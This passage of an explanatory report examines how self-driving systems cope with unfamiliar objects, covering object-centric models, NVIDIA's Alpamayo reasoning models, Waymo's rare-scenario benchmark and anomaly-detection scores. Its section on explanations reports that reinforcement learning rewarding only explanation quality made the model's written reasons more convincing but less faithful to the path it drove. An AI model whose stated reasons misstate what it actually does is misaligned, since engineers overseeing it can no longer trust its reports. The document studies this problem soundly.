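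Experiments on simpler images gave some support to the idea of separate parts. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that a modular network generalized better than a single large one on pictures assembled from several component images.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) make a more careful comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They generated scenes with three to six objects and trained models to answer questions about them. They set aside 20% of the possible combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, for testing, and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations. The ordinary model was DINOv2, with 256 patch codes per image. The object-centric version compressed these into seven slots, one for the background and one for each possible object. The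 table gives the accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex, one of three types of scene.

| Combinations in training | Patches, small answering model | Slots, small answering model | Patches, larger answering model | Slots, larger answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots helped most when the model answering the questions was small. With a larger model, patches did better when the training data were varied, and the two were nearly equal when the data were not. Slots also helped more on CLEVRTex than on the other two types of scene, where the small model gained at most 1.6 percentage points from them. Slots can therefore save data and computation, which is useful in a car, but they did little to prevent the collapse when combinations were scarce.

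Kapl and colleagues also confirmed that variety in training images matters more than quantity. Nearly all their models did at least as well when trained on about 16,000 images from the most varied set as on 40,000 from the next most varied one.

In another test, the answering model received the true properties of every visible object, so perception errors were impossible. On CLEVRTex, it was almost always right about new combinations when its training data covered 80% of combinations, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy when the data covered 20%. A planner could have similar trouble even if the detector identified every part correctly. The towed pickup in Phoenix may have been such a case.

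### When one part hides another

In most of these grids, both attributes stay visible when combined. For example, a digit keeps its shape in any colour. But on the road, a Christmas tree hides much of the person carrying it, and a sheet hides its wearer's legs.

The same subtraction could in principle produce a code for a carried tree:

code(carried tree) = code(rooted tree) + code(carried ladder) − code(ladder against a wall)

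Someone carrying a ladder remains mostly visible, so the sum represents a tree with a clearly visible carrier, while the camera records a tree that hides its carrier. A mattress would be a better example than a ladder because it also hides the person carrying it. Engineers who want a detector to cope with unfamiliar objects should probably collect examples of people behind bulky things as well as people holding things.

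The sum can still hold when one part hides another. If a sheet covers the arms of everyone who wears it, the missing arms are part of the sheet's effect. The sum breaks when that effect depends on who is wearing the sheet. The same sheet may end at an adult's shins but reach the ground on a child, so it hides the child's feet but not the adult's.

Suppose a detector's raw score for "person" is 4 for an adult in a coat, 3 for a child in a coat and 1.5 for an adult in a sheet. If the codes are factored and the readout is linear, the score for a child in a sheet is 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5. With independent scoring, this becomes a share of 0.62, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If hiding the feet lowers the raw score by 1.5, to −1, the share falls to 0.27 and the detector misses the child. These numbers are invented, but in tests on real street images, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors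 miss people more often when their legs are hidden.

The theorems apply to the codes, so the pixels themselves don't have to add up. A network trained on many partly hidden people could learn to give a person nearly the same code whether or not the legs are visible. Experiments would need to test how well this works for trees and sheets. It can't work without some cue that a person is there, but movement and height may provide one even when the person is covered.

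A list of parts also leaves out how they are arranged. Uselis and colleagues illustrate their 2026 paper with a cat on a person and a person on a cat, and acknowledge that their lists of concepts do not capture which attribute belongs to which object or how objects are positioned relative to each other. The list "person, tree" describes both someone carrying a tree and someone walking past one. A model could correctly identify the person and the tree and still not give the planner enough information to leave room for the branches.

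Tracking could distinguish the two by comparing their velocities. But a model that only adds up a value for each part cannot learn whether two things are equivalent, as *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) points out. Adding a value for the person's velocity to one for the tree's doesn't show whether the velocities match. Such a model also cannot learn rules that depend on context, such as obeying a stop sign on a post but ignoring one on a T-shirt. Networks with several nonlinear layers can learn both, but the guarantee that comes from adding up parts doesn't cover how those layers handle a new pair.

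Object-centric models may have an advantage here. Kapl and colleagues cite two studies of agents that learn by trial and error, one by Yoon and colleagues and one by Haramati and colleagues. The studies found that giving each object its own code helped mostly in tasks where objects interact. In the Haramati study, the agent arranged objects on a table with a robot arm, and it could also handle more objects than it had trained with. But when a tree half hides a person, the model has to separate the two before it can give each its own code.

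## Does reasoning in language help with unfamiliar objects?

The sentence "A man is carrying a tree along the kerb" states a relationship that the list "person, tree" leaves out. Several developers therefore want a car's software to describe a scene in words before it chooses a path.

Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of images and texts, many from the web. The web has photographs of people bringing home Christmas trees and of children in Halloween costumes, so the model may recognise both even if no car in the fleet has recorded them. They then train the model on driving to produce a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, can reason in text, and outputs a driving path.

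### The claim

Olson, the May Mobility chief executive who gave the disco-ball example, compares this approach to a 16-year-old who has just finished driver's education. He told Tech Brew that a system that memorises cases needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving, while one that can reason about how people behave needs "a lot less data".

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in January 2026 when he presented Alpamayo, the company's family of vision-language-action models. ICTbusiness' *CES 2026* quotes him as saying nobody can collect every possible scenario, but that rare ones will be "decomposed into quite normal circumstances that the car knows how to deal with". According to TechInformed, he described this kind of reasoning as the basis of NVIDIA's approach to safety.

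NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) provides some evidence that more driving data alone won't be enough. Quadrupling the training data from 500,000 to 2 million video segments cut a small model's error by less than 1%, although the number of training steps stayed the same.

Huang is in effect predicting compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. This could fail even if the model recognises every part. For Koopman's loose stop sign, the description has to include that a worker is holding the pole, and the model must have learned what that means for the car.

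### From picture to path

Alpamayo-R1 first turns each camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. In the paper's example, a 448 by 280 pixel image becomes 160 tokens, each covering a 28 by 28 pixel square. NVIDIA's tests used two front cameras, one with a 120-degree view and the other with a 30-degree view. At the example's resolution, and with an ordinary flat projection, a 1.8-metre person 50 metres ahead would be about 5 pixels tall in the wide image and 30 in the narrow one. The person and the tree would share a few tokens at most, so the model might be unable to tell them apart.

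Next, the model writes a short explanation. NVIDIA's timing test allowed 40 text tokens, or roughly 30 words. A good explanation would mention a pedestrian carrying a large tree along the right-hand kerb, while a bad one might mention only a bush, or leave the object out because a traffic light seems more important.

The model has to infer that the tree will move with the person and that the car must leave room for the branches. It could mention both the person and the tree and still treat the tree as rooted in the ground.

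The explanation should lead to a decision. Each of NVIDIA's training examples contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15. For the tree carrier, the right pair might be to yield and to shift left within the lane. The causes mentioned in an explanation are not restricted to a list. This combination suits unfamiliar objects fairly well, because they rarely require an unusual manoeuvre.

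Finally, the model produces a path of 64 points, one every tenth of a second. "Shift left" doesn't specify a distance, so this step has to set one. If the model learned that distance from examples of passing ordinary pedestrians, the car may still clip the branches, even though they appear in the explanation.

If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work 77% of the time. Real errors are less independent, and some are harmless. For example, a model that writes "large object at the kerb" without identifying the person may still leave enough room.

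### How engineers build and train the model

Alpamayo-R1 starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, only 24,700 of which concerned driving videos. NVIDIA then added more driving examples and trained the model in three stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to output paths. Engineers convert the acceleration and curvature at each of the 64 points into special tokens, 128 in all, which the model learns to predict the same way it predicts words. They also train a second network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth path in a few steps. In Alpamayo 1, the version NVIDIA released to developers, the language part has 8.2 billion parameters and the action expert has 2.3 billion.

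The second stage teaches the model to write explanations, using 700,000 video segments with what NVIDIA calls "chain of causation" labels. An annotator first watches the two seconds before the driver reacted and lists anything that might have mattered. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from the list, and explains it using only what was visible before the driver reacted. NVIDIA wants people to check about a tenth of the labels, and uses language models such as GPT-5 to write the rest. Nobody asked the drivers why they braked or swerved, so the labels are plausible reconstructions of their reasons.

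The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene, and receives rewards for a good explanation, for a path that matches the explanation, and for safe, smooth driving close to what the human driver did.

Waymo's *EMMA* (2024) relies on language even more heavily. It is built on Google's Gemini and writes all its outputs as plain text, including the path, the objects it detects and the layout of the road. Writing out a path token by token is slow. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 took 222 milliseconds to do it, compared with 9 milliseconds when it used its action expert.

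Waymo has also made NaiveEMMA, a much simpler version of its research model EMMA, as a baseline for outside researchers. According to *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), NaiveEMMA combines the views from eight cameras into one image of 768 by 768 pixels, an average of about 270 by 270 per camera. It receives no earlier images, so it cannot detect that a tree is moving. It also produces no written reasoning.

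### The same model with and without reasoning

NVIDIA ran the most direct test of whether reasoning helps. It trained the same small model (half a billion parameters) three ways: on paths alone, on paths with short manoeuvre labels such as "steer left", and on paths with full explanations. Each version proposed six paths per scene. The table shows the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six, over about six seconds.

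| Training | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Paths and manoeuvre labels | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Paths and explanations | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations reduced the error by 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in challenging ones. But manoeuvre labels, which give no reasons, produced about half of the improvement in challenging scenes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model choose a manoeuvre before it generates a path.

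The explanations also gave the model extra information during training, some of it from GPT-5. Training on them might have improved the model's driving even if it produced no text while driving. NVIDIA could check this by running the fully trained model with its text output switched off.

Scoring only the best of six paths also understates the error, since a car can follow only one. When NVIDIA scored the path the model rated most likely, the average error was about 2 metres.

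In simulation, the model drove through 75 difficult 20-second scenes. With reasoning, it left the road in 11% of them instead of 17%, or about 8 scenes instead of 13. NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users, but this was a drop from 4% to 3% of scenes, a difference of less than one scene, and the margins of error (3 and 2 points) overlap widely. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same with reasoning (0.87 km) as without (0.86 km).

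NVIDIA chose the simulated scenes for their dense interactions between road users and gave no separate result for unfamiliar objects. The 13% gain is for difficult driving in general, so the gain for a carried tree could be larger or zero. The company also drove a test car through city streets without a human taking over, but such a drive is weak evidence of how the car handles rare objects.

The results for NVIDIA's 2026 models don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 1.50 km between incidents in 913 simulated scenes, according to NVIDIA. Alpamayo-R1 averaged 0.50 km, but in a different set of scenes. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that practice in a simulator improved a much smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, by 48.9%.

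### Waymo's rare scenarios

Xu and colleagues describe a dataset that can be used to compare models with and without language on the same rare scenes. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. In a check of the selection method, automatic rules reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original.

One of the largest groups of scenes involves animals, furniture, large boxes and other things that don't belong on a road. Other groups cover events such as aggressive cut-ins and freeway merges, which can be rare without involving an unfamiliar object. The rules also depend on labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so they may miss scenes where the software overlooked the object. Waymo partly makes up for this by having Gemini search its recordings for particular rare objects.

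For each scene, trained raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns a score according to how close it comes to a rated path:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the larger of two ratios, the forward distance between the two paths divided by the forward tolerance and the sideways distance divided by the sideways tolerance. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres forward and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. The model's score is its highest against any of the three rated paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

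This scoring method works well for judging whether a car should stop, swerve or carry on, but it is too coarse to judge whether the car will clear a tree's branches. Suppose the best-rated path passes the tree with 0.8 metres to spare after three seconds. A path 0.9 metres closer would hit the branches and still get full marks at that moment. A path that resembles none of the rated ones gets the minimum score of 4, whether it is harmless or runs someone over.

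Xu and colleagues report these results for six of the models that outside teams submitted. The results date from autumn 2025, so newer models may do better.

| Model | Writes out its reasoning? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

Poutine, the winner, reasons in language, but UniPlan, which doesn't, beat the other two models that do. One of those two, AutoVLA, scored barely higher than Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network that predicts the path directly from image features. *Alpamayo-R1* overstates the result when it cites Poutine's win as a demonstration that reasoning models excel in rare scenarios. Poutine's lead over AutoVLA could come from training, since its reinforcement learning rewarded the same score that decided the competition,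 while AutoVLA's rewarded staying close to the recorded path. The models also had different training data.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that adding other driving datasets clearly helped the language models but did little for UniPlan and DiffusionLTF, a pattern that could matter more for unfamiliar objects. They suggest that written reasoning helps a model carry knowledge between datasets that look different. If so, it might also help a model apply what it learned from web images to the road, but testing this would require training the same model on the same extra data without the reasoning. The scores in the table are averages over all the groups of scenes, so a model with a high score doesn't necessarily handle unfamiliar objects well.

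### Asking models about strange objects

CODA-LM tests more directly whether language models can describe unusual objects, though it doesn't involve driving. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about the CODA images that ordinary detectors had failed on. In one task, the model has to say what an object marked by a red box is and why it matters to the car. A language model then scores the answer against a reference answer. The team rescaled these scores to a maximum of 100, and people checked the scoring.

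OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best-known model in the test, averaged 56 on this task. Its lowest mark in any category was 41, for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The marks reflect the quality of the explanation as well as recognition, so a mark of 41 doesn't mean that the model failed to recognise 59% of these road users.

Chen and colleagues then trained a small open model on more than 9,000 other CODA scenes, which took three hours on eight processors. It scored 78 overall and 74 for vulnerable road users, a large improvement for little effort. However, the training scenes came from the same collection as the test scenes, so many of the objects were no longer new to the model. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for collecting examples as for reasoning in language.

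The red box also made the task easier, because the model didn't have to find the object. When the researchers asked GPT-4V to describe whole scenes in ordinary prose, its descriptions focused on conspicuous things and tended to leave out minor obstacles. They got fuller descriptions by having it fill in a form with a heading for each type of object, including "other".

These models date from 2024 or earlier and are now obsolete. On LingoQA, a set of questions about general driving scenes, GPT-4V scored 59.6, while NVIDIA reports a score of 79.2 for Alpamayo 2 Super. Newer models would presumably do better on CODA-LM too, but we can't infer how much better from progress on ordinary scenes.

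### Invented causes and missing ones

Language models sometimes describe things that aren't there. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that after the second training stage, its model could cite causes that were absent from the scene. The car might then brake for a nonexistent pedestrian, which is dangerous in fast traffic.

Leaving out a real object is usually worse. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model approached a construction site and wrote that it was following a red car in smoothly moving traffic, without mentioning the barriers. After reinforcement learning, it described the construction area and wrote that it was moving right to avoid the barriers. The average score for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5.

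Another AI model gave those marks by comparing each explanation with a reference, usually one written by a language model. If the reference describes the tree carrier as a bush, the driving model gets a high mark for making the same mistake. NVIDIA found that GPT-5's judgements of the training labels agreed with people's 92% of the time, but it tested this on a sample of typical driving scenarios, where such mistakes are less likely.

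### Does the car do what the explanation says?

A correct explanation can also have little to do with the path. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model's explanation described stopping at a junction and then accelerating, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA measured this by checking whether the manoeuvre in each explanation matched the path. It compared the model before reinforcement learning with versions trained on different combinations of rewards.

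| Rewards | Explanation mark (out of 5) | Explanations that match the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good explanation | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Good explanation, match and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the quality of the explanations, they became more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. Adding a reward for explanations that matched the car's actions fixed most of this but didn't reduce close encounters. Close encounters fell most with the safety reward, which penalises dangerous paths regardless of the text.

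Even in the final version, about one explanation in six didn't match the path. The true figure may be lower, because NVIDIA counted an explanation as a mismatch if its software couldn't interpret it. So an engineer who reads "yielding to a pedestrian with a tree" can't be sure the car is yielding.

A match doesn't prove that the explanation influenced the path either. The action expert also receives information from the images, so it could produce the same path without using the text. Engineers could test this by editing the explanation. If they replace "a pedestrian carrying a tree" with "a tree" and the path stays the same, the words had no effect on how the car treated that object.

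### The web has rare cases too

A model trained on web data inherits the web's own heavy tail, including the gaps that Uselis and colleagues found in captioned images. Christmas trees and costumes are popular subjects, so they are probably among the easier cases. A local custom or a new kind of delivery robot might hardly appear at all.

Web photographs also tend to differ from a car's camera images. People photograph costumes from close up, from the front and in decent light, but a car may have to recognise the same costume from behind, at dusk, in a few dozen pixels.

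Text can fill some of the gaps in image data. A model trained on text about people carrying Christmas trees home could recognize a mass of branches with legs as a person carrying a tree, even if it was trained on few pictures of this. This ability is the best argument for adding language to vision, but the published driving tests don't measure it. A good test would use objects that are common in text and rare in images.

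Developers may lose some of this knowledge when they shrink a model to fit in a car. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intended the first Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller ones. A teacher doesn't have to label recordings in real time. But the smaller model learns from the scenes in those recordings, and if none include costumes, it may not learn what the teacher learned about costumes from the web.

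### Time to think

Writing an explanation increased the time Alpamayo-R1 needed to produce a path from 29 to 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card. At 45 mph, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is small compared with the roughly 42 metres Uber's car would have needed to stop from that speed.

The delay is small because the text is short. At the same rate, a 200-token explanation would take 350 milliseconds, or about 7 metres of travel. The computers in cars are also slower. According to an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's November 2026 article, Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from image to path on the company's in-car computer, or 3 to 4 metres of travel at 45 mph. This model has about 2 billion parameters, compared with Alpamayo 1's 10 billion.

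Developers also try to save time by having models reason only when a scene seems to require it. Alpamayo 2 Edge skips the explanation in routine driving, and an earlier research model, AdaThinkDrive, learned through reinforcement learning when to switch between fast and slow thinking.

For unfamiliar objects, the weak point is the decision to start reasoning. If the fast part of the model misclassifies a person carrying a tree as a roadside bush, the scene looks routine and the slower reasoning may never start. Engineers could measure this by comparing how often the slower reasoning starts when the same people appear with and without a tree or costume.

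## Can a car respond safely without knowing what an object is?

A car must detect an odd object before it can reason about it, slow down for it or request human help, but it doesn't need the right label to detect it. To pass someone carrying a Christmas tree, the car has to detect something solid at the kerb, measure its movement and leave enough room.

A car can detect an object without identifying it in two main ways. Geometric methods measure which parts of the space around the car are occupied and how whatever occupies them is moving. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels or lidar points that belong to no known class.

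### Occupied space

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells, for instance cubes 20 centimetres wide, and stores the probability that each one contains something solid. If a laser pulse comes back from 18 metres away, the cell at that distance is probably occupied and the cells between it and the car are probably empty. The pulse gives no information about the cells behind the occupied one, so they stay unknown.

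Each new reading changes the odds that a cell is occupied, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

new odds = old odds × q / (1 − q)

Here q is the probability of occupancy based on the new reading alone. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and three pulses in a row each give q = 70%. The odds rise to (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, or a probability of 93%. The rule treats the readings as independent. The calculation doesn't use the object's class, so a carried tree fills cells just as a parked car does.

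Class-free tracking adds an estimate of each object's velocity. The software groups neighbouring points into clusters, matches each cluster to the most similar one in the next scan, and calculates velocity from the change in position. If the centre of the tree carrier's cluster moves 0.7 metres in half a second, the object is moving at 1.4 metres per second. An error of 10 centimetres in each position would make that speed uncertain by about 0.3 metres per second. The error could be larger for a tree, because the visible part changes as the carrier turns. But the track has no label, so the software can't discard the object's history when a label changes, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

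In the CODA tests, software that grouped lidar points found far more of the large unusual objects than a standard image detector did. But geometry alone can mislead a car, because steam and blowing plastic bags also reflect laser light, and a flooded road looks flat. Developers can also train a network to estimate occupancy from camera images, but it learns what solid things look like from its training data, so it may miss an unfamiliar shape.

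Koopman describes a case that would be hard for any geometric method. He saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and might have driven between them. He slowed down because something seemed odd, and then saw that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he hadn't been able to see. Laser pulses could easily miss such a cable, and the grid would then show free space between the person and the dog.

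A larger problem is that geometry describes what an object is doing now but gives little indication of what it may do next. A child standing under a sheet at the kerb fills similar cells to a bush of the same size, and both have zero velocity. If the planner treats every still object of that size as a possible pedestrian, the car will keep slowing down for bins and bushes, but if it treats them all as fixed, the car will not be ready when the child steps out. Even a rough label such as "might be alive", which geometry doesn't provide, would help.

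### Three ways to score an unfamiliar pixel

Anomaly segmentation starts with a model that assigns every pixel or lidar point a known class, such as road, car or person. The software then computes an anomaly score for each pixel or point and flags those above a threshold.

The simplest anomaly scores use the classifier's confidence. One method subtracts the largest softmax share from 1. The tree carrier in the earlier example had shares of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, so its anomaly score would be 0.62. Softmax can give the same shares whether the evidence for every class is strong or weak, so a second method uses the largest raw score, which was 1.31 for the tree carrier. If every raw score were 5 lower, the shares would stay the same but the largest raw score would drop to −3.69. Both methods fail if the classifier is confident and wrong, for example if it gives the whole shape a high score for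 vegetation.

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations for the same pixel. If x is the list of numbers that describes the pixel inside the network, the ratio is

LR(x) = p(x | unfamiliar object) / p(x | known class)

Nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar objects, so the numerator has to be estimated from substitute examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) pastes objects from other photographs into street scenes and trains a small classifier to distinguish their pixels from ordinary ones. If the classifier gives a probability P that a pixel is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar and ordinary pixels are equally common in training, the ratio is P / (1 − P).

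An ordinary classifier of this kind tends to give confident answers about pixels unlike anything in its training data. To reduce this, Hölle and colleagues have theirs output two amounts of evidence, one for each explanation, and calculate

LR = (evidence for unfamiliar + 1) / (evidence for known + 1)

When the evidence is 19 for "unfamiliar" and 0 for "known", the ratio is 20. When both are 0, the ratio is 1, which is a better answer for a pixel the network has no basis to judge.

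Mask-based models work with whole regions. The network proposes perhaps 100 masks, each covering part of the image and each with a class and a confidence. A pixel looks anomalous if no confident mask covers it. In one version the score is the smallest value, over all confident masks, of

1 − (how strongly the mask covers the pixel × the mask's class confidence)

If a road mask covers a pixel with strength 0.95 and has a confidence of 0.9, the pixel gets a score of about 0.15. A sofa in the road leaves a hole in the road mask, and the pixels in that hole score near 1 if no other mask covers them.

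*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes software that looks for such holes directly. It cuts out each hole and uses CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, to compare it with descriptions of 19 known classes. If one class gets more than 80%, the software treats the object as familiar and sets its anomaly score to 0.05.

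### How well the methods do

The two standard measures are average precision and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pixel as anomalous catches more anomalous pixels but also flags more normal ones. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, with 100% as a perfect score. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal pixels the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better.

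A small false-positive rate can still mean many false flags. A 1280 by 720 photograph has 921,600 pixels. If an unfamiliar object covers 10,000 of them and the method flags 95% of those at a false-positive rate of 2.11%, it correctly flags 9,500 pixels and wrongly flags about 19,000.

RoadAnomaly, one of the most widely used tests, has 60 images of animals, rocks, debris and other unexpected things on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two main tracks. Its Anomaly Track has 100 test images with objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and its Obstacle Track has 327 with small obstacles on the road. The table combines results listed by Hölle and colleagues with those in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, October 2025).

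| Method | RoadAnomaly: average precision | RoadAnomaly: false positives at 95% | Anomaly Track: average precision | Anomaly Track: false positives at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 96.39% | 4.30% | 68.88% | 54.33% |
| OodDINO | 95.21% | 2.11% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hölle and colleagues | 92.95% | 4.81% | 94.19% | 5.82% |
| UNO | 85.50% | 7.40% | 96.33% | 1.98% |
| Nayal and colleagues | 50.02% | 61.55% | Not listed | Not listed |

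OodDINO has the best score in Nayal and colleagues' table, though PixOOD has slightly higher average precision. Nayal and colleagues' own method needs no extra training. It sorts each image's pixels into five groups with similar features and flags a group if more than 30% of its pixels have a low maximum raw score. According to Yan and Elger, the simplest method, which uses the largest softmax share, reaches only 20.59% on RoadAnomaly, so the field has improved a lot.

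The scores don't transfer well between tests. PixOOD leads on RoadAnomaly, but on the Anomaly Track it flags more than half of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. RbA, a mask-based method, falls from 90.28% average precision on RoadAnomaly to 66.82% on ADE-OoD, a set of images from general photo collections, and its false-positive rate rises from 4.92% to 82.42%. Published scores also differ for the same method on the same 60 images. PEBAL, an older method, has 62.37% in one table and 45.10% in another. A lead of one or two points on RoadAnomaly therefore means little.

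RbA performs excellently on the Obstacle Track, with an average precision of 95.12% and a false-positive rate of 0.08%. The track has small obstacles on a road surface, which are a common hazard. The road around them is fairly uniform, which probably makes them easier to pick out than a strange object on a busy pavement.

### Harder scenes in three dimensions

Results for lidar are much worse. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 scans in 52 real scenes for *DriveOSS*. They used six cameras and a 128-beam lidar in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Some scenes contained objects that the models had no class for, such as cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts. They placed some of these objects themselves and came across others while driving.

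LIDO, a method designed for this task, wrongly flagged 32.66% of normal points when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. That was the lowest false-positive rate of any method, but LIDO's average precision was only 4.44%. The method with the highest average precision, 12.57%, had to flag every normal point to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

The test scans contain an average of about 308 points on unfamiliar objects. If a scan has roughly 100,000 points in all, LIDO would correctly flag about 290 of the 308 and wrongly flag about 32,600 others, or about 110 for each correct one. This estimate is roughly consistent with LIDO's published score of 1.07%, which Yan and colleagues calculated by dividing the correctly flagged points by all points that were either flagged or truly unfamiliar.

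Flagging outliers also made the software worse at recognizing ordinary things, because it replaced correct labels with "outlier". LIDO's average score for the 19 known classes fell from 41% to 23% on the same scenes. Adding cameras gave no consistent improvement.

These results probably understate what a car could do. The models worked from single scans, but an object is much easier to accept as real when it keeps its shape and moves steadily for a second. None of the models had trained on examples of anomalies, whereas many of the best image methods train on images with objects pasted in. Yan and colleagues plan to add occupancy prediction, which would let researchers measure whether a model detects the space an unknown object occupies even when it mislabels the object.

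### Why a costumed child may not count

All these benchmarks define an anomaly as something outside a list of known classes, usually 19, that includes "person". A child in a dinosaur suit is therefore not an anomaly, and a method that flags the suit as strange could even lose marks for a false positive.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs mostly concerns new kinds of object. A costume instead changes how a familiar kind of object looks.

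DriveOSS also fails to test the case of the carried tree, because its known classes include "person", "vegetation" and "trunk", which cover every point on the person and the tree. A model could get full marks by labelling the legs "person" and the rest "vegetation", even though that mistake would lead a planner to treat the branches as stationary. If the person were carrying a ladder, which DriveOSS counts as unfamiliar, the model would have to flag the ladder but not the person.

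Some of the methods have the same gap built in. Yan and Elger's filter suppresses anything that CLIP confidently matches to a known class, including a person. This is reasonable if another part of the software has already detected the person, but otherwise the filter might remove the only sign of them, which is the hole in the road mask. Hölle and colleagues note that their method tends to leave out the tyres of unfamiliar vehicles, because ordinary cars have tyres too. It might likewise leave out ordinary shoes under a costume.

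So a score of 95% on RoadAnomaly is good evidence that a method can find a cow on the road, but very weak evidence about how it handles children in Halloween costumes. Geometric methods should do better with both the tree and the costume, since something solid is there in either case.

### One real flag in 2,100

Suppose a better detector can recognise when any object is unfamiliar, including people in costumes. It catches 95% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 1 object in 100,000 is unfamiliar, the share of flags that are correct is

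(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.000475

or about 1 in 2,100. Among 100,000 objects, the detector flags the one unfamiliar object with 95% probability and also flags about 2,000 ordinary ones. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 ordinary object in 105,000.

Repeated observations help if the errors are independent. Requiring a flag in three frames in a row would then cut the false flags from 2,000 to 0.8 and still catch 86% of the unfamiliar objects, so slightly more than half of the flags would be correct. However, real errors tend to repeat, because something like a van painted with pictures of cyclists looks just as odd in the second frame as in the first.

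Ignoring objects far from the car's path reduces the number of false flags. If a car passes 1,000 objects an hour, the 2% rate gives 20 false flags an hour. If only 1 object in 50 is close enough to matter, the car has to deal with one false flag every two and a half hours. But the proportion of correct flags stays at 1 in 2,100, unless unfamiliar objects are more common near the car's path than elsewhere.

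### When does stopping pay?

A flag that is almost certainly false could still justify stopping, because hitting a person is so much worse than a needless stop. Suppose it is 10,000 times worse, and let p be the probability that the car will hit someone if it carries on. Stopping has the lower expected cost if

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 1

which means p must be above 1 in 10,001, or about 1 in 10,000.

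The risk on ordinary streets regularly exceeds this threshold. If one in 1,000 pedestrians waiting at a kerb stepped out in front of the car, the rule would make the car stop for every waiting pedestrian. If a quarter of truly unfamiliar objects were people the car would otherwise hit, each of the detector's flags would have about a 1 in 8,400 chance of marking such a person, and the car would also have to stop for all 20 false flags an hour.

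The car would also need very accurate probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a type of object carries a collision risk below 1 in 10,000 per encounter, engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a collision. They are unlikely to have that many for an unfamiliar object.

Needless braking can also be dangerous. A driver behind may not react in time, passengers can fall or hit the seat in front, and a car that stays stopped may block an ambulance. In September, Hively (2026) reported in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that riders had complained about sudden stops, but complaints alone don't show how often the cars brake without cause or how many people get hurt.

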